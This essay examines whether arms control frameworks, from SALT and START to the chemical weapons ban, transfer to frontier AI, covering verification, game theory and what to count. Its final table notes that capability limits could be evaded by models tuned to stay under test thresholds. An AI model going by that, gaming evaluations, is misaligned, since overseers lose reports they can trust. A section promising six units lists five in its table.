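# Whether Arms Control Frameworks Transfer to Frontier AI

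## What arms control is and what frontier AI is

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use, by treaty or by informal restraint. The best-known examples are the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, but states have also tried to limit battleships, poison gas and germ weapons this way. Since 2023, governments, researchers and AI companies have asked whether arms control could also limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The question has had practical relevance since the United States and China agreed in 2026 to talk about AI.

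### The idea and its aims

Arms control took its modern form around 1960. In the decade after the Second World War, the United States proposed various schemes for disarmament, the reduction or abolition of weapons. They failed, mostly because the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that Western governments thought essential. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) describes how officials and analysts then turned to partial measures, which they came to prefer to call "arms control".

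The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote the lasting definition of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces the passage. They wrote that a state's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither seeks, reduce the cost and risk of the arms competition, and limit any war that does occur. Arms control therefore aims to make war less likely, reduce the damage if it comes, and lower the cost of preparing for it.

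Schelling and Halperin deliberately left reducing the number of weapons off their list. The omission annoyed the disarmament movement, and some of its members regarded the two as traitors to the cause. A missile in an open field is a tempting target for a surprise attack, so its owner may feel pressed to fire it early. A missile on a hidden submarine creates much less of that pressure, so two rivals could agree to build more submarines and both be safer. Henry Kissinger, writing in the same period, wanted controls that would keep an equilibrium between retaliatory forces instead of eliminating them. Donald Brennan, who edited one of the field's founding collections of essays, proposed testing any scheme by whether it removes more danger than its control measures add. That test is useful for AI too, because limits and inspections would carry risks of their own.

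Earlier thinking held that rivals had to settle their quarrels, or at least calm them, before they could limit their weapons. The founders of arms control theory, Schelling's generation, thought the order mattered little because the prospect of nuclear annihilation was bad enough to outweigh ideology. Larsen and Wirtz describe this as among the most controversial parts of the new theory. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on the same idea, which requires a shared fear. It is much less clear with AI than it was with hydrogen bombs whether the two governments fear the same thing, and fear it enough.

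Arms control also doesn't need a treaty. In 1991 and 1992, the American and Soviet (later Russian) presidents each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without negotiating a text. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) find that an agreement's legal status seems to have had little effect on its success. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, but they have kept some promises that no court could enforce.

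### Kinds of agreement

Some arms control agreements limit the number of weapons. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the kind that can reach the other's homeland. Other agreements limit types of weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but did not cover missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Bans go further and forbid all members from having a whole category of weapon, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does with germ weapons.

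Limits on testing apply earlier, while a weapon is still in development. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But banning one method can shift development to another instead of stopping it. The nuclear-weapon states continued testing underground and kept producing new designs, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history from an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons.

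Non-proliferation prevents more states or groups from acquiring a technology that some already have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Confidence-building measures lower the risk that states misread each other's actions, without limiting any capability. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.

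The agreements below come up again and again in arguments about AI. The dates are those of signature.

| Agreement | Year | What it limited | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Total tonnage of the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy | No. Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
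| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised states | Yes, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Yes |
| SALT I | 1972 | Numbers of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers; in the companion Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, missile defences | No. The launcher freeze ran out in 1977, and the United States left the companion treaty in 2002 |
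| INF Treaty | 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No. The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | No. It expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Yes |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each side | No. It expired in February 2026 |

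The four agreements listed as surviving in the last column are rules open to all states, and none limits how much a great power may own of something it wants to keep. The five agreements in which rival powers capped or cut their own major forces have all ended. That doesn't necessarily mean they failed, since several had fixed terms and START I ran its full fifteen years. Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a matter of degree, and cite the INF and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties as agreements that worked until technology or politics undid them. Still, a limit on frontier AI between the United States and China would more closely resemble the agreements that ended.

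### The nuclear treaties in 2026

Comparisons between frontier AI governance and arms control have become popular at a bad time for arms control. When New START expired in February 2026, Washington and Moscow had no bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that week in a podcast, *(Just Like) New START is Over*. They also mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If the deal existed, it produced no visible results. By December, the United States was not negotiating with Russia or China in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits in the meantime, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had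 called for a "new era" of arms control that includes China.

The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear reductions, lays much of the blame on Trump in its editorial. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points to obstacles that would have troubled any American president: Russia's war in Ukraine, and worry in Washington that China's nuclear build-up has made the American arsenal too small. The centre doubts that governments can adapt the old two-superpower model to three nuclear peers. Arithmetic supports this doubt, because two states can both accept equal arsenals, but if each of three states wants as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of numbers above zero satisfies all of them.

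Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for 80 minutes. In a statement, they repeated an older formula that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable for the dialogue and no plans for arms control talks. Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals.

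The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row. The conferences take place roughly every five years, and the latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the latest failure to one paragraph, which said that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the paragraph. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international safeguards.

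Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional dispute blocked everything else, as in 2015 and 2022, and that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. This may oversimplify a little, since the conference president, Do Hung Viet, described difficulties with more than one section of the draft. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". States remain bound by their obligations without a final document, however, and a better gauge of the treaty's health is whether members stay in it. Iran is the case to watch. The United States and Israel went to war with it on 28 February 2026, and in September a senior Iranian security official said, in an interview covered by Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), that the decision to leave or stay would depend on Washington. In late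 November Iran's foreign ministry still said that Iran had made no decision and remained a committed member, according to Mamaev (2026), in *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия*.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban the underground nuclear tests that the 1963 treaty still allows, but it has never entered into force. Lederer (2026) notes in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States, Russia and China all refuse to ratify it. An informal moratorium has still achieved most of what the treaty was meant to achieve. IPPNW says every signatory is complying, but no one can be sure of that, because Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia each threatened to resume testing. The moratorium has outlasted New START, a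 ratified treaty with inspections, but a government can abandon it with an announcement.

### Frontier AI and its inputs

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developer first trains it on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions, and then trains it further by rewarding success at tasks such as writing software. The resulting model is general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, find a flaw in a computer system and help plan an experiment. Leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

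Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A network with 500 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens of data needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, close to 10^26. More compute, well used, has tended to give a more capable model.

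Chips matter because they perform those operations. If 40 per cent of its speed goes into useful work, a specialised AI chip capable of 10^15 operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26, while 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days. Few companies can design or manufacture the best chips, and a state without access to them cannot easily improvise a substitute. Chips also matter after training, because their number determines how many copies of a finished model can run at once.

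A data centre lets thirty thousand chips work as one machine. It needs fast networks because the chips constantly exchange results, and cooling because they produce heat. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, including its share of the other equipment, the site draws roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a town. Developers cannot construct such a building quickly, and its power supply may take longer than the building.

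Algorithms, the third main input, include the design of the network and the methods for training it. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If a new method halves the requirement, the 96-day run takes 48 days, or 15,000 chips do the work of 30,000. An algorithm is knowledge, so a researcher can take it to a new employer in her head. Data and skilled staff matter too, but developers can copy much of the data, and much of the skill ends up as better algorithms. So two of the three main inputs are large physical things, as missiles and reactors are, but improvements in the third can steadily reduce how much of the other two a developer needs.

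Algorithms, the third input, may soon improve faster. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that "they could be close to automating AI research". If AI systems do the research, algorithmic progress could speed up without new construction.

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and note that private industry and research organisations do most of the work on it. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, has one use and one sort of owner. But Lamberth and Scharre are writing about AI in weapons, a narrower subject than the development of frontier models, so their points may not apply to both. The same caution applies to a more hopeful argument from Perry World House, which considers the speed of AI progress a real but overstated obstacle to agreements, because armed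 forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement made now would govern capabilities that stay in flux for years. This is plausible for nuclear command systems, but less reassuring if the concern is what a model can do as soon as its developer finishes training it.

### Why rivals build when both would prefer not to

No state can be certain what its rival intends. Larsen and Wirtz describe how, without trust, each government interprets news of the other's military programmes in the worst light. When one state starts a programme for its own protection, the other sees a bid for superiority and responds, and the first takes that response as proof that it was right to begin. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps each state takes to be safer leave both less safe. It can produce an arms race that neither state wanted.

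Game theory makes this idea more precise. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, described military preparation, and even war, as a nonzero-sum game, in which both players can gain or both can lose. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose states A and B each choose either to restrain themselves or to build. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. Higher numbers are better.

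| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

A promise does not help, because each side would gain by breaking it, but repeating the game can. Suppose the game continues indefinitely, each state values every round at a fraction d of the one before, and each responds to a single act of cheating by building in every later round. Lasting restraint is then worth 3/(1 − d), while cheating is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good whenever d is one half or more, so two states that care enough about the future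 can keep a bargain without a court to enforce it. This assumes that the victim notices the cheating and still has time to respond. That was usually a fair assumption with warheads, since a few hundred extra would not have decided a war. But if one state's AI programme pulled far enough ahead, the other might have no chance to respond.

The numbers in the table are also open to dispute. Perhaps a state that builds alone gets only 3, while mutual restraint is worth 4, because a race is dangerous even for the winner. Then neither state gains by betraying a partner who restrains, and the only reason to build is fear that the other side will. With the remaining payoffs unchanged, a state does better to restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. This second game is closer to the security dilemma as Larsen and Wirtz describe it. It is also much easier to escape, because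 good evidence of the rival's restraint is enough, while the prisoner's dilemma also requires a credible penalty. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is over which game the United States and China are playing. People who expect the first country to build a vastly superior system to dominate the rest tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who expect that neither country could control such a system tend to see the second game.

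Applying arms control to frontier AI raises three questions. The first is which parts of arms control transfer to a general-purpose technology that companies build, and which parts depended on specific features of warheads and missiles. The second is whether limits require parity, meaning that rivals are roughly equal in a capability, or whether a leader and a follower can also strike a bargain. The third is how transparency and restraint, each of which gives a rival something it can use, fit into a competition that neither government means to give up.

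## What it means for a framework to transfer

People who say that arms control transfers to AI can mean four different things. The strongest claim is that governments can copy a treaty or an institution almost whole. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and its nuclear inspections, come close to this. A more modest claim is that governments can reuse a method, such as counting a scarce physical input, without the rest of the treaty. Some people mean only that a concept from arms control, such as the security dilemma, helps them understand the rivalry over AI. Others want governments to learn from a past arms control failure.

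The evidence needed to show that a framework transfers depends on what is being transferred. Copying a treaty requires AI to resemble the original weapon in nearly every respect that made the treaty work. Reusing a method requires resemblance only in the features of the technology that the method depends on. Borrowing a concept requires a similar pattern of incentives. Drawing a warning may require very little resemblance, since the lesson can be that AI is different. A long list of differences between a warhead and a language model is therefore a good argument against copying treaties, but a fairly weak one against the other kinds of transfer.

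Withdrawal clauses are an example of a reusable method. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how a set of arms control and environmental treaties could end. None specified when its work would be complete, and they mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke would keep such a clause in an agreement that caps training compute, but he recalculates the notice period. If a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and started building a data centre, the members would need to be free of the cap before that state caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The notice period would have to change if data centres could be built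 faster.

Most academic work on the comparison doesn't propose copying treaties either. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

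Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, security and strategy between states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation inside a single country. In the first area, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would not give a leading AI developer much time for safety work. Works in the last area draw on reactor licensing, which has little to do with arms control, so the popularity of the nuclear analogy is not the same as support for a treaty.

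Her central finding is that researchers use the analogy in several ways that require some common ground but no close similarity. Some adapt mutual assured destruction to AI, where rivals would deter each other from a bid for dominance by threatening the data centres it would need. Some treat the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a warning against schemes that lock in one country's lead. Hatz also describes a use outside the four claims above: because serious people proposed radical things in the 1940s, it is easier to propose radical things for AI.

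This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it leaves open how often the lessons are right. Hatz does not count how many works use the analogy in each way. Her criteria would also have excluded an author who found the comparison useless and recommended nothing.

### The argument for transfer and its conditions

A government weighing up an AI agreement needs more than a useful concept. It needs an argument roughly like this:

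1. Arms control worked when certain conditions held.
2. Frontier AI meets those conditions, or governments can arrange things so that it does.
3. So similar agreements can work for frontier AI.

The argument depends on which conditions it lists. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, offer a usable list, divided into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends most on a weapon's military value, which is set against its "perceived horribleness", including the injuries it causes, the harm to civilians and the danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether states can say clearly what they forbid, whether they can comply in practice, whether they can check each other's compliance, and how many of them have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth add that new agreements tend to build on older ones, and that fear of retaliation in kind does more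 than law to make states comply.

Their main example contrasts nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, but they are so effective that the states that have them won't give them up. Gas also has some military value, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most states have renounced it anyway, because the advantage was small compared with the suffering and the enemy could respond with gas of its own. Restraint was weaker when the victim could not respond in kind. Germany used gas in the Second World War, but never against powers able to retaliate.

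Feasibility can matter just as much. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and again in 1139, but within decades it was in widespread use because each ruler wanted crossbowmen despite the bans. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, by contrast, kept firearms out of general use for some 250 years. Guns were at least as useful as crossbows, but one government ruled the country, and in 1607 it made all gunsmiths move to a single city, where it approved almost no orders for guns. The few companies that make advanced AI chips are a similar bottleneck, although no single government rules over all of them.

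Scharre and Lamberth write about military uses of AI and do not score technologies. The table applies their conditions to limits on nuclear arsenals, the ban on chemical weapons and a possible limit on developing frontier AI. "Favourable" means the condition makes control easier.

| Condition | Limits on nuclear arsenals | Ban on chemical weapons | Limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Unfavourable: decisive in war | Favourable: useful but seldom decisive | Unfavourable: governments expect great military and economic value |
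| Perceived horribleness | Favourable: Hiroshima, and fear of something far worse | Favourable: an ancient taboo on poison | Mixed: grave warnings, but experts disagree |
| Clear line | Favourable: inspectors can count launchers, though the rules are long | Favourable: "no gas" | Unfavourable: the same model has harmless and dangerous uses |
| Ability to comply | Favourable: governments own the weapons | Favourable: armies can fight without gas | Mixed: governments can give companies orders, but better algorithms raise capability under a fixed compute cap |
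| Ability to check | Favourable: missiles and silos are visible | Mixed: states can make gas in secret | Mixed: large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Few states needed | Favourable until China's build-up | Unfavourable: many states can make gas | Favourable for now: the United States and China lead |
| Earlier agreements | Favourable after 1963 | Favourable: bans on poison go back centuries | Unfavourable: none limits frontier development |

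The entries shouldn't simply be added up, because the effect of each depends on the others. High military value ruled out a nuclear ban but not a cap on numbers, because a cap let two rivals each keep what they most wanted. The chemical ban needed many members, which was tolerable because few of them badly wanted the weapon. Frontier AI awkwardly combines high value with no obvious line between what to allow and what to forbid, and its one clearly favourable entry will get worse if the cost of a given capability keeps falling. The nearest precedents for that combination are submarines and bombers. States tried to permit some wartime uses of both and forbid others, but the rules collapsed in war.

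The premise about history is sound, but some of the successes are weaker evidence for AI than others. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at control, from ancient India to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. By their ratings, nine failed or did not last long, three collapsed after the Cold War, and the outcome of another three is unknown. That leaves 29 that worked at least in part. But those 29 include bans on things states barely wanted, such as weapons on the moon, in Antarctica and on the seabed, and bullets whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Such bans are easier to agree to, so the better evidence for AI is the handful of agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited missiles they valued highly. Even there, Scharre and Lamberth think it helped that only two parties had to agree and that the limits applied in peacetime.

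The premise about AI is weaker, partly because AI is so general. Scharre and Lamberth write that a pledge of "no AI" would be like a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. But they also point out that states had no trouble defining a submarine or an aeroplane, and never needed to restrict civil aviation in order to regulate bombers, so a general-purpose technology can have controllable applications. This argument is convincing for applications such as the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons. It is much less help to someone who thinks the danger lies in the general model itself and therefore wants to limit the model rather than particular uses of it.

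Finke argues that governments could change the conditions, because states that strongly believe in a danger accept things they would otherwise refuse. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three or higher, and members of the NPT later let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities, an unprecedented concession. Finke assumes that states negotiating over AI would feel a comparable fear. He notes that leading AI figures from the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect, but those people are not governments. He also reasons that states willing to negotiate would probably share the conviction, but this assumes what is in doubt.

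Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He judges AI less favourable than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions, and his index of coordination difficulty ranks transformative AI as harder than climate change and nuclear weapons. Computer proof checkers have confirmed his theorems and the index's arithmetic, but the scores in the index are his own judgement, and he calls the index heuristic. The theorems also assume the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, an assumption that is disputed.

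If both premises hold, it follows only that agreements *can* work. Scharre and Lamberth state that states may still refuse to comply even when every condition is favourable.

### What the record of past agreements can support

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University used the university's database of arms control agreements to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how members check on one another. Agreements in the top category give an independent body access to confirm what states declare. In the next category, states only report on themselves, and in the one below that, members can raise concerns but nothing binding follows. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight.

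States keep signing arms control agreements that have no inspections, which counts against the claim that arms control is impossible without them. Some of these agreements work. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets has no formal verification, and armies have mostly kept to it. But it is easier to do without oversight when cheating would gain a state little, and secretly training a much better AI model could gain it a great deal.

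Wan and colleagues also found that 17 new agreements with independent verification appeared in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, and that those conditions have passed. The trend is striking, but the categories look loose, since their examples from the era of independent inspection include the SALT agreements, under which each superpower watched the other with its own satellites. The work came out of a two-day research sprint and is best treated as preliminary.

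*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same event, tests whether agreements on more dangerous weapons have stricter checks. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features of their verification, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but politics can outweigh the effect of risk. START I scored almost 40 points more than the Biological Weapons Convention (58.69 against 18.82), though both cover weapons that could kill millions. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks from each other. They expect reporting duties and checks triggered by specific events to carry over to AI more easily than deep access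 to models and training data.

There are too few relevant cases to turn such data into a forecast. Suppose that ten past agreements closely resembled a future American–Chinese agreement on AI, and that eight of them held. Even if the ten were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 44 to 97 per cent. Ten is also a generous estimate. The closest precedents are limits that rival great powers placed on their own main forces, and several of those involved the same two countries and grew out of one another, so they hardly count as separate trials.

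The sample is also not random. A database of agreements leaves out every weapon that states never agreed on, and Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. Imagine that governments considered limits on 100 weapons, reached agreement on 30 and kept 20 of those agreements. Two thirds of the agreements worked, but only a fifth of the weapons came under lasting control. The second figure is the one needed to judge whether an AI agreement will ever exist, and nobody knows its real value. Nor can anyone observe how the Cold War would have gone without its treaties, a limitation that Hatz reports from several of the works she reviewed.

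The record can refute sweeping claims. Hostile states have let each other's inspectors onto their missile bases, which disproves the claim that rivals never accept intrusive checks. The Uppsala scores also give some reason to expect a weaker system from a large multilateral negotiation than from a bilateral one. They cannot support a statement such as "an AI treaty has a 30 per cent chance of success".

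### Objections from difference

Critics of the comparison usually point out that AI is software, that private companies develop it, that it changes fast, and that it has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) favours arms control but explains why software is a problem. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurement. Inspectors under the INF Treaty, for example, measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can distinguish AI models in this way. Researchers can study a network's inner workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

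Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that trying to count and cap AI like weapons is a "category error". The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say that rivals compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that none of these can be inspected or capped. (Their closing note discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the article.) Yet they also want Washington to deny those same inputs to China and other adversaries, including chips already in circulation. If the United States can track chips closely enough to keep them out of China, some of the same tracking could help verify an agreement. Export controls have the advantage of not needing China's consent, though Dodge and Hochberg admit that the current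 ones leak.

They also expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law, and cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. This may be right, but the objection applies to arms control with any such adversary and isn't specific to AI. It also sets a very high standard for success, since Scharre and Lamberth count several of those Soviet agreements as successes despite the violations.

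Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a report on AI systems that may one day design their own successors, argues that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic expects that it would do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But the report warns, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Outsiders might not even notice a secret training run, let alone prove that none was happening, and Anthropic calls detectability "a lower standard than verifiability". It adds that "none of this is necessarily impossible in principle", and cites the INF Treaty as an example of a verification system that states did build. It worries, however, that such systems and the trust behind them took decades to develop.

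Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the line about silos as evidence that the history of arms control is an inadequate model, but he omits the words about detectability. The full line is harsher, because it implies that even the easier task is hard, but also narrower, because it is about detection rather than arms control as a whole. Goldstein is more convincing when he adds that Anthropic's report never mentions China, since no global pause is possible without China's participation. He thinks Beijing wants safeguards largely to reduce the American lead, but that the attempt may still be imperative.

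The comparison with silos is also a little unfair. Silos are large and fixed, so the missiles in them are among the easiest weapons to find. A training run happens inside a large building that uses a lot of power, and it is much easier to detect the computers there than to tell what they are doing. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker on this basis, which suggests that verification might become a problem of a size nuclear inspectors have handled before if an agreement focuses on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

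The role of private companies is a real difference, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists were. He adds that much of AI is easy to replicate once someone has done the expensive work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for dealing with private ownership, since it covers a private chemical industry and obliges governments to open commercial plants to inspectors. Governments that can license drug factories can also license data centres. Copying is a harder problem because model weights, unlike nerve agents, can be sent by email.

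Speed is a more serious problem for treaties. McNamara estimates that the nuclear non-proliferation framework took about 25 years to negotiate and put into effect. Rules can also fail when the technology changes. In 1899 governments banned gas in projectiles but not in canisters, and Germany used this loophole in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they address a weapon's purpose than when they specify technical details. That is hard to apply to AI, because a compute threshold is a technical detail and a model's purpose depends on its user.

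One response is to start with something quicker than a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. McNamara revives a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary step and then presses the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first. That seems optimistic, because a step by a power that is already behind gives the leaders little reason to follow.

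Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, draw a different conclusion from the same problem. They argue that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write regulations, and that decisions about releasing a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. According to the summary in Arms Control Today, they belong to a group of experts that wants governments, companies and security specialists to shape the technology together before today's choices become hard to change. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 to discuss AI's effect on nuclear and biological weapons. Acting early avoids the delay of a treaty, but it depends on the cooperation of the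 same companies that are moving faster than states can regulate.

The alarm that followed Hiroshima, which several works in Hatz's review contrast with today's disagreement about AI, did not produce a treaty. The Baruch Plan failed, and the NPT came 23 years after the bomb. States have also restrained themselves without a shock, as in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. But that ban was narrow and required armies to give up little, so it is weak evidence about a technology that governments expect to be decisive.

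A shock might not lead rival governments to agree on limits. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Such an event could frighten governments into talks, but Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson, asking why a rival that could soon have such a capability would want meaningful limits on it.

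## What an agreement on AI could limit

An arms control agreement needs to limit something that both parties can count. What they fear, such as a surprise attack or a rival strong enough to dictate terms, usually can't be counted, so negotiators limit an object associated with the danger. The choice of object matters a great deal because each side remains free to improve whatever the limit leaves out.

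### What SALT I left out

In 1972, SALT I froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Launchers were convenient to count because a silo takes a long time to dig and a satellite can photograph it. The agreement did not limit warheads, which were much harder to count because several can sit under one nose cone, where no satellite can see them.

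The United States had already begun to fit its missiles with multiple warheads, each aimed at a different target. Its Minuteman III carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon typically carried about ten. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and began deploying them in 1975, and its largest missile, the SS-18, eventually carried ten warheads. A silo counted as one launcher whether the missile inside had one warhead or ten. By the end of the decade, each side had thousands more warheads than in 1972 without having broken the freeze. In one respect this was more dangerous than a larger number of single-warhead missiles, because an attacker could destroy ten warheads by hitting one silo.

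SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which made adding warheads to each missile the obvious way to expand. The treaty didn't cause the American multiple-warhead programme, which began in the 1960s, partly as an answer to missile defences. Something similar had happened after the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers. The navies then competed in cruisers, many of them close to the permitted 10,000 tons each.

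START I began counting warheads in 1991, 19 years after Washington and Moscow first agreed to limit launchers. The count was still imperfect, because each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads, whatever a particular missile carried. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more bombs. Negotiators on AI would probably not have 19 years to correct a bad first choice of what to count.

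### Six things to count

People have proposed at least six units for an agreement on AI.

| Unit | What it captures | What escapes it | What would probably replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The capacity to train and run models | What the chips are doing | Consumer hardware, better algorithms |
| Data centres | Large concentrations of chips | The work inside, and small sites | Many small sites linked together |
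| Training compute | The size of a training run | Better algorithms, and compute spent when a model is in use | Smaller, more efficient runs that start from existing models |
| Measured capabilities | Something close to the danger itself | Abilities that the tests miss | Models tuned to stay under the limit on the tests |
| Research activity | The source of better algorithms | Ideas that need little compute | Research relabelled as safety or product work |
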